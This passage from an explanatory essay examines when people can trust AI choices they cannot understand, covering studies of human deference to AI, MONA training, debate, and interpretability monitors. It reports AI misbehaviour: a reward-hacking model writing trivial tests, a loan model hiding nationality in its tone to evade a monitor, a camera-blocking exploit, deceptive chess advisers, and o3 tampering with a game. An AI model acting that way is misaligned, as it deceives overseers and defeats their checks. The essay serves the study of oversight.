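The last row assumes that each sound proposal earns $1 million and each harmful one costs $3 million. The leniency made money at first and later lost money, although the reviewers' skill and rule stayed the same. The rule caused the change because it gave harmful proposals an advantage if they were hard to follow.

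The reviewers may not notice, because they now catch 10 harmful proposals a year instead of 50, which makes the system look much safer. If all 100 harmful proposals became baffling, the reviewers would catch none of them, yet 67% of baffling proposals would still be sound, so a baffling choice would still probably be good.

An adviser that wants its client to lose at chess doesn't need to make its bad moves look good if the client has learned to admire moves he can't follow. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) argues that such an adviser would avoid blatantly bad moves and suggest ones that look good but turn out to be bad a few moves later. This is convincing if the client distrusts moves he can't follow, since baffling moves would then attract his attention.

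In the first game of *Deception Chess*, Alex distrusted his advisers, two of whom were liars, and avoided moves that seemed risky. At move 30 the honest adviser suggested pushing a pawn to f7 to reach an endgame he thought was winning. It looked like a sacrifice, and Alex played something else.

One of the liars had been giving Alex mostly good advice, intending to betray him later. Alex became 70% sure that this adviser was the honest one. He still won, partly because the computer he was playing collapsed before the liar could betray him. This was only one game, but Alex passed up a good move out of suspicion and still failed to identify the liar he trusted most.

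### Whether people accept advice they can't judge

How much the excuse matters depends on whether people defer to AI advice they can't judge. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer.

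In the second experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the questions. People who could ask for AI advice declined only 3%, although all the AI's answers were wrong ones prepared by the researchers. In a later experiment, participants lost money for each wrong answer and saw a reminder of this before every question. People without AI then declined 41% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 8%. One experiment also measured confidence. When no money was at stake, access to AI raised average confidence from about 30 points to 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

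The participants' trust in the model was understandable, because AI usually answers ordinary questions correctly and they couldn't have known that the researchers had chosen questions this model gets wrong. But an overseer is in the same position when a reliable system handles an unusual case.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles that have tempting wrong answers but can be solved with a little thought. In their first experiment, people who consulted the AI followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. In another, they paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. A company's directors would rarely get such quick feedback.

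The wrong advice in both studies seemed plausible, unlike a baffling choice, which seems wrong. The doctors in Festor's simulated ward stopped most of the advice that looked unsafe. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people accept advice they can't check, but weaker evidence that they accept advice that looks wrong to them. People would have to trust the AI's reputation over their own judgment to accept such advice.

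*Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) is the most direct test of how an AI's reputation affects trust, though it is small. Thirty-two people played the video game StarCraft II, and some were told that their AI opponent was superhuman. Novices who knew this rated their trust in it at 4.8 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for novices who faced the same kind of AI without knowing. Experts also trusted it more when they knew, at 4.6 compared with 3.25, but intermediate players trusted it less, at 3.0 compared with 3.75.

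With three skill levels and three conditions, each group had only about three or four people, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Most of the study's data come from players simulated with a language model. Some of the simulated experts attributed the AI's unconventional tactics to its "superior strategic planning". That is very close to the presumption of hidden reasons, but it is only a language model's prediction of what people would think.

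People sometimes credit AI with powers they have seen no evidence for. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), 238 people found made-up AI predictions about themselves highly believable. Those who believed astrology-based predictions tended to believe the AI's too. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants could take a guaranteed dollar or give it up for a chance at a better reward. The odds of giving it up were more than three times as high when they thought an AI was predicting their choice as when a random wheel set the reward. Human predictors had a similar influence in everyday scenarios, so some of the effect may come from respect for authority in general.

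Other research finds that people rely on AI too little. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that people keep giving weight to their own first assessment even though the AI is often more accurate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. When the AI was better than the person, the two together did worse than the AI alone, by about half a standard deviation. In one study of diagnosis, physicians using GPT-4 scored 76% and physicians without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. These results support the claim that human vetoes waste good advice.

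People also become more cautious when an AI would act for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people three AI advisers that responded to everyday moral dilemmas. When choosing which one to ask, participants most often picked the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. In new hypothetical tasks, participants rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices when they would only consult one, and in 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf. They might have rejected an AI even more often if it offered no reasons they could follow.

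Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond AI advice* that people often ignore accurate advice and rely too much on inaccurate advice because they can't tell the two apart well enough. The story of move 37 encourages people to trust AI more whether or not its advice is accurate. This may help someone who has been rejecting good advice, but someone who has been accepting bad advice will accept more of it.

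## What could justify acting on a choice nobody understands

A measured record is a much better reason to trust an AI than a story about Go. On 20 February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, asked his Twitter followers to imagine having cancer and choosing between an AI surgeon that couldn't explain how it worked but had a 90% success rate and a human surgeon with an 80% success rate. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética*, a Spanish-language critique, translates the tweet.

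On those figures, a ban would leave ten more patients in every hundred uncured. Hinton had already argued in a 2018 interview, quoted in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, that it would be a disaster if regulators insisted on knowing how an AI system works.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing why it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilizes mood. Surgeons had a clear theory for radical mastectomy, that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from coming back, but clinical trials eventually showed it was false. A hospital that allowed only treatments doctors could explain would have performed the mastectomies but not prescribed lithium.

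MASAI, a Swedish trial, measured the reliability of breast-cancer screening supported by AI. According to a summary by the physician Rob Parisien, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. The AI decided whether a scan needed one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious spots. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, with no increase in false alarms and 44% less reading work. Nobody had to understand how the AI scored a scan. But radiologists still read every scan, so the trial supports using the AI's advice and provides little evidence about replacing radiologists.

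### How good the record has to be

The size of the stakes determines how reliable a baffling choice has to be. Suppose a sound choice gains G, an unsound one loses L, and refusing leaves things as they were. Accepting pays on average if:

*chance that the choice is sound > L ÷ (G + L)*

For the reviewers in the earlier example, a harmful proposal cost three times what a sound one earned, so they needed more than 75% of the baffling proposals to be sound. If they had refused every baffling proposal from the start, they would have given up $50 million in the first year. When a bad choice could lose 99 times what a good one would gain, the chance that the choice is good has to be above 99%, and few records are long enough to establish that.

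The formula needs the success rate for choices nobody understands, which is usually lower than the overall rate. The patient in Hinton's example is asleep and can't judge individual cuts, but a nurse who sees the AI start on the wrong lung has information that the AI's 90% cure rate doesn't account for, and she should stop the operation.

### What a record covers

Hinton's example also assumes that one success rate fits every patient. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* objects that treatments often work differently for different people, especially in surgery and cancer care. If the AI fails only in cases where the human would fail too, everyone should choose the AI. But the same averages could come from a hospital like this invented one:

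| | Cured, of 90 routine patients | Cured, of 10 unusual patients | Total cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI surgeon | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Human surgeon | 73 | 7 | 80 |

An unusual patient who chose the AI because of its 90% overall cure rate would cut her chance of a cure from 70% to 20%. If the hospital can recognize such patients beforehand, it should send them to the human and everyone else to the AI. This would cure 95 patients, more than either banning the AI or always trusting it.

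A system's record can also stop applying when people use it for something new. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues discussed a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as safer than average, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The reason was that hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them.

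The prediction was accurate as long as hospitals kept treating these patients as before. A hospital that used it to decide which patients could go home would have taken away the care that made it accurate.

A good track record is a reason to trust only the kinds of choices people have tested, under the conditions in which they tested them. The Go program KataGo had an excellent record until an opponent began choosing the positions. For many strategies, nobody can collect a record. *Domain-Level Explainability* (Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) expects AI to find superhuman strategies outside games, and cites AlphaGo's move 37 as a reason. But because people often can't test such strategies in the real world, the paper concludes that trust will have to come from explanations.

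Andrulis and his coauthors want explanations that an expert in the field could use without knowing anything about machine learning. The system would have to describe the future it expects, what would happen if circumstances changed, the risks, and how well its model fits the situation. This would have helped the directors who couldn't see why their adviser wanted to pay double for chips. But Andrulis and his coauthors don't have a method for producing such explanations, and they doubt that a simplified model of a superhuman strategy would preserve what made it superhuman.

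### Training a system to take steps people can endorse

Researchers at Google DeepMind have instead tried to keep the system's behavior within what its overseers can understand. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that when a reward may be wrong, people can't always tell whether a strategy they don't understand is a real discovery or exploits a flaw in the reward. This problem didn't arise in Go because the reward was correct.

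MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It changes what a system learns from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows from it:

*value of an action = reward now + later rewards that the action leads to*

A system can therefore learn to take an odd step now because it makes an exploit possible ten steps later. Under MONA, later rewards don't count:

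*value of an action = reward now + the overseer's approval of the action*

The overseer bases her approval on how useful she expects the action to be in the long run, and she has to decide before anyone sees the result. The system can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that look worthwhile to her. A step that makes sense only because of an exploit she hasn't imagined gets no extra approval.

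Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three small tasks. In one, a language model had to write tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned points if the tests were correct and the program passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. It scored higher than the MONA model during training, but its programs did worse on proper tests the researchers had held back.

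In another task, a model reviewed loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalized any mention of it, and then decided using only the rewritten text. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrites. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an English teacher's identical finances with more doubt, and the monitor didn't detect this. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it did about as well as possible without that information.

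The last task was a simple grid in which a program was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so a program can score twice by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from DeepMind's published data that a neural network did this in 91.5% of games after ordinary training and in none after MONA training. The MONA version behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

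That version had a perfect overseer, which the researchers could provide because they already knew the right way to play. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced it with one that had learned from examples to predict good and bad behavior. His best program never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of games. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original, so it may not have learned much yet. The result doesn't show whether an imperfect overseer would be good enough after full training.

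MONA's safety also depends on not basing approval on results. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the job. The new model soon learned to hint at nationality in a way the copy would pick up.

A drawback of MONA is that it would probably have ruled out move 37. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult or impossible to reach with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people. Systems trained with MONA can still become better than humans, since recognizing a good plan is easier than inventing one, but they won't learn good strategies that their overseers can't recognize. The researchers intend MONA for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for those of early 2025, whose mistakes they expected people to catch.

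An overseer could recover some of the lost strategies by getting help. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a prediction market or a whole research team. Either could take weeks, because the approval is only needed during training. A panel of professionals with a modern Go engine would have approved P10. But the overseer then has to trust the helpers. Traders might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary, correctly predict a high score, and never mention the cheating.

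MONA removes the reward for long plans the overseer can't understand, so she has the easier job of judging one step at a time. It doesn't prevent single-step exploits, and the system still gains if it can make a bad step look good to her.

### Decisions that owe people an explanation

A cancer patient may care only about being cured, but someone who has lost a government benefit will usually want to know why. The law generally requires officials to explain such decisions, according to a report to a US federal agency cited in *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024). Abiri thinks AI systems that nobody can explain lack legitimacy, because the public can't judge whether they are fair or hold anyone to account. He calls this the "opacity deficit".

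Reasons also help people find mistakes. Suppose a system decides disability claims correctly 95% of the time and officials do so 90% of the time. If an official tells a claimant that she was refused because she went back to work in May, she can show that she didn't. If the system refuses her and she hears only that it is right 95% of the time, she has nothing to dispute, even if her case is one of the 5% it gets wrong. Appeals might correct enough of the officials' errors to make the final decisions more accurate than the system's.

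Abiri proposes that a country's citizens help write a constitution for AI, which developers would have to use when training any frontier model for that country. The public would then know the principles behind the systems that govern them. But Abiri accepts that the reasoning in a particular case may still be obscure even when the principles are clear, so the claimant might know the rules without knowing why she lost.

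*Black-box assisted medical decisions* extends the demand for reasons to doctors, arguing that proper care includes being able to explain a diagnosis or treatment, partly out of respect for the patient's dignity. That matters, but a patient can choose better odds over an explanation. It is harder for a government to make that choice for everyone it refuses.

### Trust on the evidence people have

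Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its AI model to behave, covers the case where Claude is confident that defying its overseers would be good. Anthropic wants Claude to hold back even if it is right, because people don't have Claude's evidence and the company wants them to be able to trust Claude on the evidence they do have. Anthropic accepts that this will sometimes prevent a good action.

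This allows something like move 37. Claude could recommend paying double for chips and argue for it as well as it can, but it should not place the order after the directors have said no, however good its reasons are.

Microsoft took a similar position in September 2026, when it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under this code, OpenAI's o3 would have had to lose to the chess engine instead of tampering with the game. The code would not have made the tokamak controller any safer, because nobody had thought to make a rule about those coils until the controller used them.

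Both documents describe what the companies want, but training may not produce it. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training, and it plans to have a revised version guide development from 2027. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Overseers therefore still need ways to check for themselves.

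### Turning bafflement into something people can check

Overseers can sometimes bring back part of what made move 37 safe to accept, which was a fixed objective, a quick verdict and a judge whom AlphaGo couldn't gain by misleading. Four methods help with the verdict or the judge:

| Method | What it helps restore | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions registered beforehand | Verification | The system can influence the result, or the prediction is only a proxy for success |
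| Small, reversible trials | Faster verification, with less to lose | The harm appears only at full scale, or the system behaves better in trials |
| Independent systems | Verification that doesn't rely on the first system's word | The systems share the same mistakes |
| Debate | A reason not to mislead the judge | The judge prefers the more persuasive side, or nobody can point to the flaw |

None of them provides the objective, so the directors still have to decide what they want from the company and find out whether the adviser has the same goal.

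Predictions are less independent than they look when the adviser's actions can affect the outcome. An order for ten years' supply of chips could itself push up the price, making the adviser right about the price even if there was never a shortage. The directors should ask the adviser to predict something the order can't affect, such as how many new chip factories will open late.

A trial helps even if the directors learn nothing new about the adviser, because it reduces what they can lose. In the chip example, a shortage makes the ten-year contract worth $11 billion more than buying as needed and the two-year contract worth $4 billion more. Suppose that without a shortage, the long contract loses $33 billion and the short one $3 billion. The directors then need to be more than 75% sure of a shortage to sign for ten years, but only 43% sure to sign for two. When they couldn't tell which objective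 their adviser had, its recommendation let them be about 53% sure of a shortage, which is enough for the short contract but far too little for the long one.

Asking a second AI works well if it makes different mistakes. About 26% of the invented business adviser's baffling recommendations were sound. If a second AI approves 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones, about 62% of the recommendations it approves are sound. But if the two systems learned from similar data and share half their mistakes, the second AI approves 60% of the unsound ones, and only 35% of the recommendations it approves are sound. Building the second system differently may not be enough, since Go engines with different types of neural network still fell for versions of the same trap.

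### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, with each rewarded only if the judge sides with it. They explain the idea through Go. A weak player can't tell who is ahead halfway through a game, but if two equally strong programs play on from there, he can count the score at the end. He has to follow only one line of play, even though the programs search an enormous number of possible moves.

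In a debate, statements take the place of moves. If the adviser says a shortage is coming, its opponent can attack the weakest step in its argument, such as a claim about one factory's output. The directors may be able to check that claim even though they couldn't have judged the whole plan. A debater that lies gives its opponent an easy way to win, so lying should no longer help.

Irving and his coauthors support this with a result from complexity theory. A judge who can quickly check a written proof can settle problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle problems in PSPACE, a class that is believed to be much larger and includes finding the winner in many board games. The result assumes that the judge never makes a mistake about the final step.

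"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which a program had to identify handwritten digits from only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, it was right 88.9% of the time. The debaters could pick misleading pixels but couldn't invent any, whereas real advisers can invent evidence.

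Two years later Beth Barnes and Christiano described a problem that had come up when people held debates. A dishonest debater can make a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show the judge why. A baffling business plan could easily lead to this kind of argument, because it depends on many small estimates. Debate also fails if the two systems cooperate, as the two liars in the chess game did against the honest adviser.

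### Teaching AlphaZero's chess ideas to grandmasters

It would be better still if people could learn to understand the choice. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract new chess ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

The researchers started with positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that separated the chosen line from the worse ones. Each direction was a candidate concept, an idea that AlphaZero might use in many positions.

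Most candidate concepts were not useful, because they represented ideas people already had or applied to a single position. The researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept, and kept the concept only if the training helped that version in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers also removed 27.1% of the rest because they fitted human games as well as they fitted AlphaZero's.

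Each grandmaster then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

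In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to attack a knight, when the natural move was to put the bishop on a quieter square nearby. The bishop would then retreat to that quieter square when the opponent pushed a pawn to chase it away. This seems to waste a move, but the pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, and several moves later AlphaZero could give up its queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster given the puzzle had chosen the quieter square, and called AlphaZero's move clever after seeing the analysis.

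This is good evidence that people can learn some of what makes a program's play baffling. But the study had only four players and no comparison group that studied ordinary puzzles. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the grandmasters may have improved partly because they had learned to expect strange moves. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, mentions that in the later puzzles grandmasters often wrote down AlphaZero's move and then played something else.

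Unlike the Go commentaries, in which experts explained a move after the fact, the method takes its concepts from the network's own activity, so there is some reason to think they affect its play. The researchers tested this with themes that chess players already knew. When they strengthened a theme's direction inside the network, AlphaZero got better at puzzles on that theme.

A company would find it harder to repeat the study with a business adviser, because Schut and her coauthors already knew that AlphaZero's goal was to win and that its answers were very good. They only had to find out whether people could learn them. If the adviser's goal were to get as many chips as possible, directors who learned to think like it would learn to make the same mistakes.

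### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers have also tried to find out what a language model is doing from its internal activity, without relying on what it writes. In his December 2026 update, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team would no longer focus on fully explaining neural networks, which had proved difficult, and would instead work on safety tools that could be useful within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text was going better, and Anthropic was already running monitors based on such translations. But the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

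A tool like this could already be useful to the directors. If the translation of the adviser's activity mentioned a supply forecast that the adviser had failed to open, they could look for the file themselves and wouldn't need to trust the translation. Approving the purchase because the translation mentioned nothing suspicious would be riskier. Developers can plant a known motive in a model and count how often the tool finds it, but that doesn't show how often the tool would miss a motive that nobody planted.
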